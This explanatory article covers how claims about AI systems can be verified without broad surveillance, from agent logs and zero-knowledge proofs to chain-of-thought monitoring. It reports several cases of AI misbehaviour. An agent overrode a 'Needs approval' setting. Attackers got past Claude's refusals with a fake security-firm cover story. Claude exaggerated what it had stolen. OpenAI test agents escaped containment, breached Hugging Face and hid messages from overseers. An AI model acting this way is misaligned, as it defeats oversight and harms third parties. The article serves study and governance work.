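# Surveillance and verifiability: how AI systems can give public evidence without total monitoring

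## What is the difference between monitoring an AI system and verifying a claim about it?

People who use, regulate or are affected by AI systems often want evidence about them, such as what data went into a model, whether its developer tested it, or what it did on a given day. They can get this evidence through monitoring or verification. Monitoring is the continuous collection or inspection, by anyone, of information about what an AI system or its users do. It becomes surveillance when it lets the watcher learn more about people or organisations than the question requires. Verification starts with a specific claim and requires only enough evidence to check it. A claim is verifiable if someone who does not trust whoever made it can still check it.

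Someone might want to verify that an AI agent stayed within the permissions its user gave it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools, such as by sending email or editing files, and users can often limit what it may do without asking. These limits do not always hold, so a settings page is weak evidence of what an agent does. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), researchers connected the Claude chatbot to a test Gmail account and set draft creation to "Needs approval". Claude then logged a request in the browser's console indicating that a draft needed no approval.

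*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented case in more detail. A firm lets an agent read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm's policy requires a grant for every outgoing email with an attachment. A grant is a recorded permission that names the recipient and the exact file, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Suppose an outsider wants to know whether that was true in March.

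### Handing over the whole log

The firm could hand over the agent's full activity log. It might resemble the logs of TRACE, a research tool for auditing agents presented in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026). Those logs include the standing instructions to the model, its full input at each step, every tool call, every item that entered or left the agent's memory, and every change to a file. A recipient could search such a log for emails sent without approval, but would also learn what the folder contained, what the user asked for, and how the firm instructs its software.

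Even a small part of a log can reveal personal information. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 1,000 people with 17 attributes each and had an agent carry out travel, health, shopping and career tasks for them with real online tools. They then gave four language models the tool calls, without the conversations, and had them infer each person's profile. From the trace of a single task, the models got 26.25% of the attributes right on average, compared with 17.97% when they guessed without a trace. Linking one person's four tasks raised the figure to 32.77%. Only 35 of 16,000 guesses at highly specific identifiers were correct. A gain of eight points on synthetic people is modest, and is a weak basis for estimating real-world risk. But the models saw far less than a full log contains, and a real recipient could link more than four tasks.

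The recipient may also be unable to confirm the firm's claim from the whole log, because by default an agent writes its own log. If the agent leaves out an email it sent, the log looks the same as if it had never sent that email. No sound rule that uses only this log, however long it is, can therefore confirm the claim, as Zhao proves.

### Evidence for the one claim

Verifying a claim means stating it first and then collecting only the evidence needed to check it. Zhao asks the firm to name the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The slogan then becomes a specific claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March met version 3 of the policy. The relevant evidence is in three logs: the agent's log of what it sent, the authorisation server's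 log of each approval (this server is the system that issues grants), and the mail gateway's log of each delivery.

For one email in the example, the three records agree: approval at 10:02:11, delivery at 10:02:15, same recipient, same file. For another, the agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation, but the server's log shows no grant. If that log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. To confirm the claim, the auditor has to match every delivery in March to a grant. Where a storage migration has destroyed an hour of the server's log, the verdict on an email from that hour is "undecidable", and the gap should not be treated as a violation.

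The auditor now learns which file went to which recipient and when, without opening any files or reading the user's instructions. This reveals far less than the full log would, but a list of a firm's correspondents can still be sensitive.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

The auditor can tell that two records concern the same file because both contain its hash. A hash function turns data of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same data always produce the same hash, and for all practical purposes any change produces a different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same hash. The parties must agree on an exact format for the data, because the same request with its fields in a different order has a different hash.

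A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The holder's software generates a private key, which the holder never shares, and a public key, which anyone may have. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* explains such pairs through encryption, where anyone can lock a message with the public key but only the private key opens it. To sign data, the holder instead uses the private key to compute a signature, which anyone can check against the data with the public key. A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed exactly these data, but not that the data are true or complete.

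A commitment fixes data without revealing them. If a developer published a commitment to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it could not later pass off different weights as the originals. A bare hash also fixes the data, but it hides them poorly when they are easy to guess, because an outsider can hash each likely candidate and compare. A proper commitment therefore mixes in a secret random number. To open the commitment, its maker reveals the data and that number, and anyone can recompute the commitment and check that it matches the published one.

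The prover is the party that makes a claim and supplies the evidence, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype in which the agent is the prover and a gateway that permits or denies its requests is the verifier. The gateway receives the agent's public identifier, a hash of the actions the agent plans, a one-time number and a timestamp. With them comes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. Here the statement is roughly that the agent knows the secret behind its identifier and that its private attributes satisfy the policy. The gateway learns that much and never sees the secret, the attributes or the plan itself. (The plan does sit behind a bare hash in this prototype, so a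 gateway that could list the likely plans could test its guesses.)

The drawback of disclosing so little is that the proof covers only the request. An agent with a valid permit can still go on to do something else, so a proof of authorisation alone does not answer the original question of whether the agent stayed within its permissions. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat this gap as structural, since closing it takes evidence from the moment of execution, such as a signed receipt or an attestation (a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running).

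### Who the evidence is about, and who receives it

Evidence can be about a developer (which data and tests went into the model), a system or agent (whether the model in service is the one that passed the tests, or what the agent sent in March), or a user (whether this person is an adult or has authority over an account). In practice these categories overlap. An agent's log is nominally about the agent, but it also contains information about the user, which is why the profiling experiment by Duan and colleagues worked.

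The recipient of the evidence may be a named authority such as a regulator or a court, an auditor whom the parties choose, or the public. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of people who might want such evidence. A user wants to check a translation service's privacy promises before giving it sensitive documents. A regulator wants to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. An academic who lacks a company's computing power wants to study a system's effects, and a developer wants to know that its rivals are not cutting corners. To serve all of them, the report recommends verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. This standard is less strict than mathematical proof, and the report acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified.

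Evidence that suits one recipient can be useless to another, or dangerous to give them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes separate views of the same agent's activity. The user sees the consequential steps and the current state, the developer sees detailed trajectories and errors, and the auditor sees policy versions, the scope of the agent's credentials and any overrides. A person affected by the agent's action sees only that action, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy. Few rules are this specific, and *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) argues that even the most detailed regulation leaves open what must be visible, to whom and under what conditions.

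Evidence is hardest to give to the public. A regulator with a duty of secrecy can hold raw logs, and an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, but published evidence cannot be taken back, so it has to be harmless no matter who uses it.

### Evidence that anyone can check

The public usually gets a report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 transparency index of the major developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. Developers scored 34% on average for openness about training data, 31% for risk mitigations and 15% for their models' downstream effects. The index relied on developers' own reports, so a high score would have been stronger evidence that a company disclosed a lot than that its disclosures were accurate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that technical bottlenecks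 still prevent efficient audits of whether disclosures about training data are truthful. The California report recommends a "trust but verify" approach that draws on developers' knowledge of their own technology and ensures that others can validate their claims.

An outside auditor improves on self-reporting, but the reader then has to trust the auditor's competence, independence and access. Better record-keeping inside the company does not remove the need for trust either. *Right to History* (2026) distinguishes between knowing what an agent did, proving it to third parties and verifying that the agent stayed within bounds. A company with accurate internal logs knows what happened, but outsiders cannot rule out that someone edited the logs.

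When evidence is publicly checkable, sceptics can check a claim themselves. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a scheme in which a model's owner runs an evaluation once, and any number of auditors can then check claims about the model with much less work each, without trusting the owner. The test inputs must come from a public random value, such as a lottery draw, generated after the model and the audit criteria are fixed, so that the owner cannot pick easy questions. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino (2025) instead run the tests inside isolated hardware and publish the attested results in a public registry for users to look up.

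Most people will never run such a check, but nobody needs the developer's permission to run one, and a single competent critic can expose a false claim to everyone else. People still have to trust the lottery or the hardware maker, but they no longer have to trust the party with the most to gain from a favourable answer.

### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) provides a vocabulary for the general problem. Structured transparency means designing an information flow so that the intended parties learn the intended facts and nothing else. Older practices share this aim. A secret ballot gives the public a count but hides who voted for whom, and a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a bag without anyone learning what is in it. The paper builds on Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that people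 care less about restricting information than about whether its flow suits the context. For example, a patient tells a doctor things that an employer should not hear.

Three problems make it hard to verify a claim about an AI system without broader monitoring. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can technically do anything with it, so a firm that gives an auditor its agent logs cannot take them back. The bundling problem is that a fact is often convincing only alongside other facts. A driver's licence shows that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also reveals an address, and a doorman would not accept a birth date cut out of the card. Similarly, a single line from an agent's log would not be convincing on its own. The recursive oversight problem arises if the first two are addressed by appointing an overseer who sees everything and reports only the answer, because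 the overseer then has more information than anyone else and somebody has to watch the overseer.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to AI and lists a further difficulty, the edit problem, which is that a recipient cannot tell whether the holder altered the information before passing it on. For instance, a customer may wonder whether a vendor changed a model after its audit. Commitments and signatures exist largely to deal with this problem.

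The framework divides the solution into five components. The AI examples here mostly follow Bluemke and colleagues.

| Component | What it provides | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | A party can process information without seeing it | Researchers test a company's model for bias without obtaining its weights |
| Output privacy | Whoever receives a result cannot work back to the inputs | A developer publishes statistics on chatbot use, and readers cannot infer what any one user wrote |
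| Input verification | The recipient can check where information comes from | Researchers confirm which version of the model they tested |
| Output verification | The recipient can check that a computation ran as agreed | Researchers confirm that the company ran their test code unaltered |
| Flow governance | The parties with a stake control any change to the rules | A sensitive model opens to a study only after several independent bodies approve |

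With paper records, privacy and verification conflict because, for example, a tax auditor has to read the accounts to find fraud. Trask and colleagues argue that cryptographic tools reduce this conflict, because an auditor could run a targeted test on hidden data and still confirm that the test ran correctly. This would also reduce the recursive oversight problem, since the auditor would hold little information that could be abused. They acknowledged in 2020 that the field lacked general-purpose software for this. By 2023, Bluemke and colleagues could cite a joint project of Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand, which planned to let civil-society researchers use such software to audit the companies' recommender systems.

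Monitoring can also be designed to limit access to the data it collects. In *Security without Dystopia*, Eric Drexler, who proposed the name structured transparency, sketches a system for detecting threats such as planned bombings. AI models search detailed data inside a sealed environment and report only specific threats. Human investigators can make a limited number of queries about particular cases, and strong evidence allows them to make more, much as a subpoena would. Old records become inaccessible after a set time, and sensitive steps require keys from several parties. Unlike a proof about a single claim, this design still requires someone to gather all the data in a central store, so its safety depends on the rules for access and on whoever can change them.

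None of these tools determines which information flow is right. Trask and colleagues describe a malevolent actor who trains an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption, keeps every individual's data private, and uses the results to manipulate those same people. They ask for whom a supposedly ideal information flow is ideal, since those with the power to design a system may want something very different from what its users want.

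## Why monitor AI systems at all, and what does monitoring cost?

The best argument for monitoring AI systems is that people often do not know what to check for. Verification requires them to know, because it starts from a specific claim. In 2025, hackers used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to run an espionage campaign, which Anthropic discovered because it could see how its customers used the model.

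### How Anthropic found GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

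The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. The framework split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system for weaknesses or testing whether a stolen password worked, and passed them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. With this cover story, they got past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests until their sustained activity led to their detection.

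The usage records showed how the group worked. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, so Anthropic inferred that it was sifting stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person. From the timing and volume of requests, the company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building an attack on it, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step.

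Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. The investigators used Claude to process the enormous amount of data.

A narrower check might have stopped part of this attack. If Anthropic had required proof that a customer doing security tests worked for a real firm and had the target's consent, the cover story would have failed. But someone would have had to anticipate that story. Checking each request separately would have let most of them through, because the attackers had designed them to look routine and the attack was visible only in the pattern across many requests.

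### What outsiders could not check

In its account, Anthropic does not name the victims or give technical indicators, such as server addresses and file hashes, that other defenders could use to search their own systems for the same intruder. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not publish its evidence. Readers therefore cannot confirm the attribution, the number of targets or the estimate of 80 to 90%.

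There are decent reasons to withhold some of this information. Victims may not want publicity, and raw usage records could expose uninvolved people. Still, the public has to trust the account of a company with a commercial interest in it. In the same document, the company argues that Claude's abilities make it crucial for defending against such attacks.

Anthropic also could see only what passed through Claude, so its suggestion that attackers probably use other companies' models in similar ways is an extrapolation. It found signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations, and Claude's usage records would cover those teams only if they used Claude too. The records also contained false statements, because Claude often exaggerated its findings. For example, it reported that it had obtained credentials that turned out not to work. Anyone who read its output as a list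 of what the attackers stole would have overestimated the damage.

There have been other cases like GTG-1002. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 labels in the same GTG series.

### OpenAI's plan to monitor reasoning

The second major case for monitoring concerns a company's own agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI announced that it would greatly expand its monitoring of chains of thought, the text that reasoning models produce while working towards an answer or an action. OpenAI's monitoring systems check the model's available reasoning, its tool use and the order of its actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards.

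OpenAI had previously monitored reasoning mainly where its staff used agents for coding, and had paid less attention to research workloads such as the tests in which the incident began. It has since extended the monitoring to evaluations of its most advanced models and to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. It aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools, and says it is putting significantly more computing power into this work.

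Under the plan, OpenAI aims to have its systems notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams on call cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to shut down an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

These rules address a weakness that more data would not have fixed. On 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the network in its research environment. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test whose agents had turned a store of software packages into a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the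 company missed or did not act on.

OpenAI claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but this case is a weak test because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the agents had done. The claim also doesn't include how many false alarms the system raises in an ordinary week. That number matters because a team that has to pause its work over every unresolved alert will be tempted to raise the threshold for alerts.

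### Questions nobody thought to ask

Suppose that, before the incident, OpenAI had offered a proof that its test workloads had no direct access to the internet. The proof would have been valid, but the reassurance would have been misplaced, because the agents got out indirectly, through a flaw in the package store, which they were allowed to use. The agents also left one another messages in the names of folders, and it is hard to imagine anyone thinking in advance to prove that they wouldn't.

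Stored records also let investigators ask new questions about past events. After the incident, OpenAI went back through the reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. It found the model had probed systems outside its task more often as training went on, and had sometimes earned a reward for doing so. OpenAI also looked for unauthorised communication between agents during training. The overall rate had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply. A developer that had promised only to keep the overall rate steady could have proved it kept that promise even as serious cases rose.

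Other companies' records may contain more such events. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleges that the companies' models caused many such events. According to the complaint, reports after the Hugging Face incident put the number of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events under investigation at several developers first in the dozens, then the hundreds, then the thousands. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and an event under investigation may turn out to be harmless. But outsiders could hardly produce such a count, because the developers hold most of the relevant records.

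Monitoring can reveal an unexpected problem, but it cannot establish that there are none. If a monitor reports nothing, perhaps nothing happened, or the monitor did not recognise what happened, or it did not cover the part of the company where it happened.

### Company agents and members of the public

GTG-1002 and the OpenAI plan both support monitoring, but the privacy objection applies to them very differently. When OpenAI reads the reasoning of an agent attempting a test exercise, nobody has confided in that agent. The remaining objections concern cost, trade secrets and the privacy of employees, whose coding sessions are also monitored. The records can also contain outsiders' information. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and passed them to other agents. The risk of exposing such information is a reason to restrict access to test logs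 rather than to stop monitoring the agents.

To find GTG-1002, by contrast, Anthropic had to be able to examine what its customers were doing, and nearly all of them had done nothing wrong. Some signals are less intrusive. For instance, a company can count requests per second without reading them. But a legitimate firm running automated security tests may also send requests very quickly, so a person or program probably has to look at the content at some point. Anthropic says it responded to the campaign partly by improving its cyberattack classifiers, programs that sort activity into suspicious and harmless.

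OpenAI's goal of covering every workload with tools could blur this distinction. So far it has described monitoring training, evaluations and its own staff's coding. Its wording doesn't make clear whether the same system will cover customers' agents. If it does, the monitors will process reasoning about people's emails, files and purchases. Duan and colleagues inferred parts of a person's profile from tool calls alone, and reasoning would probably reveal more.

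It seems reasonable to expect a developer to monitor its own test agents closely by default. Monitoring the public needs a separate justification, with limits on what data the developer collects, who sees it and how long the developer keeps it. The following cases show what can go wrong without those limits.

### Exposed records

A company must keep records to be able to search them, and it may not store them securely. In January 2025, the cloud-security firm Wiz examined the internet-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Within minutes, it found a database that anyone could open without a password (Fortune, 2025). One table held more than a million log entries, including chat history in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor could have taken full control of the database. DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz got in touch.

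The one million figure is the number of lines in a log, and a single conversation can produce many lines. Wiz also chose not to run intrusive queries. Its findings therefore show that anyone could access the data, but not how many users the data concerned or whether someone else had already copied it.

In other cases, users had shared the conversations themselves without expecting strangers to find them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists several incidents as motivation for work on private verification. Shared ChatGPT conversations became publicly searchable, as did hundreds of thousands of shared conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Some of these conversations contained sensitive personal information. Google had indexed the ChatGPT chats that people had shared, and OpenAI then switched the feature off, according to The Insider's Russian-language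 report *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

These two incidents resulted from badly designed sharing features, so they are weak evidence about the safety of a company's monitoring records. They show how easily people misjudge who will be able to read a conversation. Chiesa and colleagues also cite reports that data brokers sold chatbot transcripts harvested through browser extensions, including patient information that healthcare workers had typed in. Those copies came from the users' own browsers, so a chatbot company could not have prevented this even by keeping no records.

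### People who read conversations

Software does much of the monitoring, but people read conversations too. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked documents and real prompts, reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the chatbot's replies. The aim was to improve ChatGPT, for example by making it flatter users less. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that OpenAI's manual safety checks are separate from this work.

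The contractors do not see usernames, and a program called Privacy Filter removes details such as names, addresses and phone numbers before they begin their review. OpenAI acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the filter can miss unusual identifying details, or content that is personal only in context, particularly in short conversations. Reviewers also receive a summary of the information ChatGPT has stored about the user, which can include personal background and sometimes a location. A contractor judging a reply's quality may therefore learn about someone's illness or marriage. That makes the review a form of surveillance, even if nobody intends harm.

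Two days after Cox's article appeared, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, meaning that no court has yet agreed that they can represent other users. According to *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026), the two allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The leaked documents support the claim that contractors read real conversations, but the figure of millions and the lack of consent remain allegations.

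The dispute over consent will probably depend on settings and notices. The setting that makes conversations eligible for review is on by default for free, Plus and Pro users, and off by default for business and educational customers. After the article appeared, OpenAI pointed to a page on its website where it says that humans may review content to "improve model performance". Users could have found that page, but in some of the conversations Cox reviewed, people asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential, which suggests they did not know a contractor might read it.

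Anthropic also has people review real conversations to improve its models. It told Cox that it does so only when a user's privacy settings allow it, and that it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses.

### Records that outlast their purpose

Investigators can use old records to answer questions that nobody had asked when the company made them, but other people can use those records too. A company that collects conversations for one purpose cannot promise that nobody will demand them for another. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* recounts how a court in a copyright case forced OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, over the company's privacy objections. The users had no part in that dispute.

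Users have limited power to undo the collection. Tom's Hardware points out that switching off the ChatGPT setting does not remove earlier conversations from OpenAI's database, and that deleting a conversation may not remove copies already in an anonymised dataset.

### Self-censorship

Monitoring may also change what people ask. Someone who expects a contractor or a court to read a conversation might leave out a symptom or a debt, and then get worse advice. This could harm mainly ordinary users, because a determined criminal can switch to a model that runs on his own computer, where no company sees the requests.

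None of the cases above measures the size of this effect. A company's logs are poor evidence of it because they omit the questions people decided not to ask. The Project Lily conversations are especially unsuitable. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that they did not think users knew humans were reading them, so the users' openness shows only what people write when they think no other person will see it. A better test would tell only some users, chosen at random, that a person may read their conversations, then compare what the two groups ask about health, money or the law. It would also record separately what each person had wanted to know.

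## How does a zero-knowledge proof about an AI model work, and what does it cost?

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to support one specific claim about a model, such as "this model produced this answer", without opening its records to inspection. The proof requires so much computation that producing it often takes hundreds or thousands of times as long as running the model.

### Checking a product without redoing it

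Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Typically one matrix holds the data and another holds the model's weights. Suppose a company multiplies A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row, and claims the result is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

A verifier can check the multiplication with less work than redoing it. The verifier picks a random list of numbers, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If r is (1, 1), then Br is (11, 15), and multiplying A by that gives (41, 93). Cr is also (41, 93), so the claim passes. If the company had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would be (41, 94), and the mismatch would expose the error.

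The company must not be able to predict r. If it knew the verifier would use (1, 1), it could change the bottom row of C from (43, 50) to (42, 51), which has the same sum. But if r were (1, 2), the correct product would give (63, 143) and the altered one (63, 144). When the verifier draws each number in r from p equally likely values, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1 in p. Real proof systems can make p so large that this practically never happens.

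The shortcut saves no work for matrices this small. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, recomputing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes about three million.

A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties. Completeness means that a prover who follows the rules will convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers formally define this last property by requiring that a program without access to the prover's secret could produce a convincing imitation of the whole exchange. The verifier could run that program itself, so it learns nothing about the secret from the real exchange.

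The matrix check is complete and sound, but it isn't zero knowledge. The verifier needs A, B and C to run it, so if B contains the weights, the verifier sees them.

### Hiding the numbers

The prover hides the numbers by committing to them and then masking everything it sends with random values. Suppose the secret is 50 and both sides do arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The prover picks a random mask, say 77, and commits to both numbers. The verifier then sends a random multiplier, say 3. The prover computes 77 + 3 × 50 = 227 and sends the remainder, 25.

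The verifier sees the 25 but can't work back to the 50. If the secret were 51, a mask of 74 would also have given 25, and every other possible secret has exactly one mask that gives 25. Since the prover chose the mask at random, the 25 is equally likely whatever the secret is.

The verifier can still check the answer, because some kinds of commitment can be added together. Anyone can combine the commitment to 77 with three copies of the commitment to 50 and get a commitment to 25. The prover opens only this combined commitment. A prover who didn't know the number inside its own commitment could prepare an answer for one multiplier, but wouldn't know in advance which one the verifier would send.

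Complete proof systems build on the same two ingredients to let a verifier check equations like A(Br) = Cr without seeing the committed numbers.

### From a network to a proof

The prover starts by committing to the model's weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes two common methods. In one, the prover hashes an encoded version of the weights in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs until only one remains. In the other, it multiplies millions of points on an elliptic curve by the weights, adds the results and keeps only the total. With either method, the prover can later prove facts about individual values. The weights don't change between requests, so the prover can compute the commitment once and reuse it.

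Next, the prover writes the model's computation as constraints, which are equations that hold only if every step is correct. The equations use a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a large prime p, with arithmetic that wraps around as it did with 101. Fractions have to be scaled and rounded to whole numbers. With a scale of 256, a weight of 0.75 becomes 192. The rounding makes the proved model slightly different from the original. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) put the relative error of modern tools at up to one part in a thousand and recommend comparing an auditor's threshold with this error.

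Constraints only have to check a result, which can be easier than computing it. Many networks divide by a square root in every layer. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a system built for the language model DeepSeek-V3, in which the prover supplies the root and the constraints check it by squaring. If the prover claims that the square root of 150, rounded down, is 12, the constraints confirm that 12 squared (144) is at most 150 and 13 squared (169) is more than 150.

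The prover also has to supply every intermediate value in the computation. These values and the secret weights make up the witness, w. The prover shows that it knows a w for which C(x, w) = y, where C now stands for the whole computation, x for the public input and y for the public output. The verifier sees x and y but not w.

#### Matrix products

Many systems prove matrix products with the sumcheck protocol, which exploits the fact that each entry in a product is a sum. The 50 in the earlier example is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. The prover draws a line through each pair of factors:

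- a(t) = 3 + t, which is 3 when t is 0 and 4 when t is 1
- b(t) = 6 + 2t, which is 6 when t is 0 and 8 when t is 1

Multiplying a(t) by b(t) gives g(t) = 18 + 12t + 2t². The prover sends g to the verifier, who checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50. The verifier then picks a random t, say 5, and checks that g(5) = a(5) × b(5), which holds because 128 = 8 × 16.

If the prover had claimed 51 instead, it would have had to send a different formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51, such as 18 + 13t + 2t². At t = 5 that formula gives 133, but the correct value is 128. Two different formulas of this type agree at no more than two values of t, so when t can take an enormous number of values, a random choice almost certainly exposes the false claim. The verifier needs only the values of a and b at the random point, not the original factors, and the prover can prove those values from its commitments.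 A zero-knowledge version also masks the messages, because g alone would reveal something about the factors.

Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a sum of 1,024 terms takes ten rounds. To check every entry of a product at once, the verifier first combines the entries using random multipliers, much as it used r in the simpler check.

#### Other functions

Networks also use functions that are awkward to express through addition and multiplication, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For these functions, the prover and verifier agree in advance on a table of valid inputs and outputs, such as (−3, 0) and (5, 5). The prover then proves that every pair in its computation appears in the table, so a false pair such as (−3, 3) would fail.

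A table for a more complicated function could become enormous, so designers break the function into parts. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn a model's scores into probabilities. Wang rewrites these exponentials as powers of two, so the prover can handle the whole-number part of each exponent by shifting binary digits and the fractional part with a small lookup table.

#### Removing the conversation

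So far, the verifier has had to send random challenges. That would suit a single auditor but work poorly for public evidence, because every sceptic would need a live exchange with the developer. A recording of someone else's exchange would prove little, since the two sides could have agreed on the challenges beforehand.

The Fiat–Shamir method replaces each challenge with a hash of the statement and everything the prover has sent so far. If the prover changes a message to make a false claim fit, the challenge changes too. A prover can still privately try many messages until it gets a challenge that lets a false claim pass, so the chance of success on each attempt has to be tiny. The result is one self-contained file that anyone can check at any time. Short proofs of this type are called zkSNARKs, where the S stands for "succinct" and the N for "non-interactive".

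Some of these systems create shared parameters from secret random numbers during setup, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore trust such a setup only if the public can observe it. Other systems use hashes instead of a secret setup, but their proofs are usually larger.

### Proofs of answers, training and properties

The most developed systems prove inference, meaning that a committed model produced a particular output from a particular input. Such a proof would help a customer who suspects that a provider advertises a large model but serves a smaller one.

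A training proof shows, for each step, that the prover ran the model on committed data, calculated the change to the weights and applied it. Researchers have started with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the much larger base model fixed. Some systems can combine the proofs of individual steps into a single proof for a whole training run.

Proving a property of the finished model is often enough. A system called zkLLMPoT proves that a trained model achieves a claimed result on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps, which can be enormous for a large model. But the proof doesn't show how the model was trained.

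#### Proving a benchmark score

Property proofs are well suited to verifying test scores. When a developer announces that its closed model scored 87% on a benchmark, outsiders usually have to trust the claim. They could put the same questions to the developer's public service, but this can be expensive, and they wouldn't know whether the service runs the model the developer tested.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proposed that developers publish a proof with a model's evaluation score. The proof shows that a model with fixed, private weights achieved that score on public inputs. The researchers designed the method for measures of fairness as well as performance, and demonstrated it on a sample of real models.

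Take an invented test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, on which a model gets 870 right. The proof could work as follows:

1. The developer commits to the weights and fixes the questions, the answer key and the scoring rule, all of which are public.
2. It runs the model on each question and proves that the committed weights produced the recorded answer.
3. For each question, a constraint compares the answer with the key and sets a mark to 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
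4. A final constraint adds up the 1,000 marks and requires the total to be 870.
5. The developer publishes the commitment, a hash of the test, the score and the proof.

To claim 871, the developer would have to change one of the marks, and the new mark would contradict the recorded answer. If it also changed the answer, it could no longer prove that the model had produced it. If it changed the weights to get a different answer, they would no longer match the commitment. The individual answers can stay secret because the public statement only has to include the total. For a fairness measure, the developer might use constraints that count errors separately for two groups of people, and prove the difference.

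### What current systems cost

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Xia and colleagues collected figures that the makers of various systems report for the resources needed to produce proofs. In the table, a model's parameters are roughly its weights, and the A100 and H100 are Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres.

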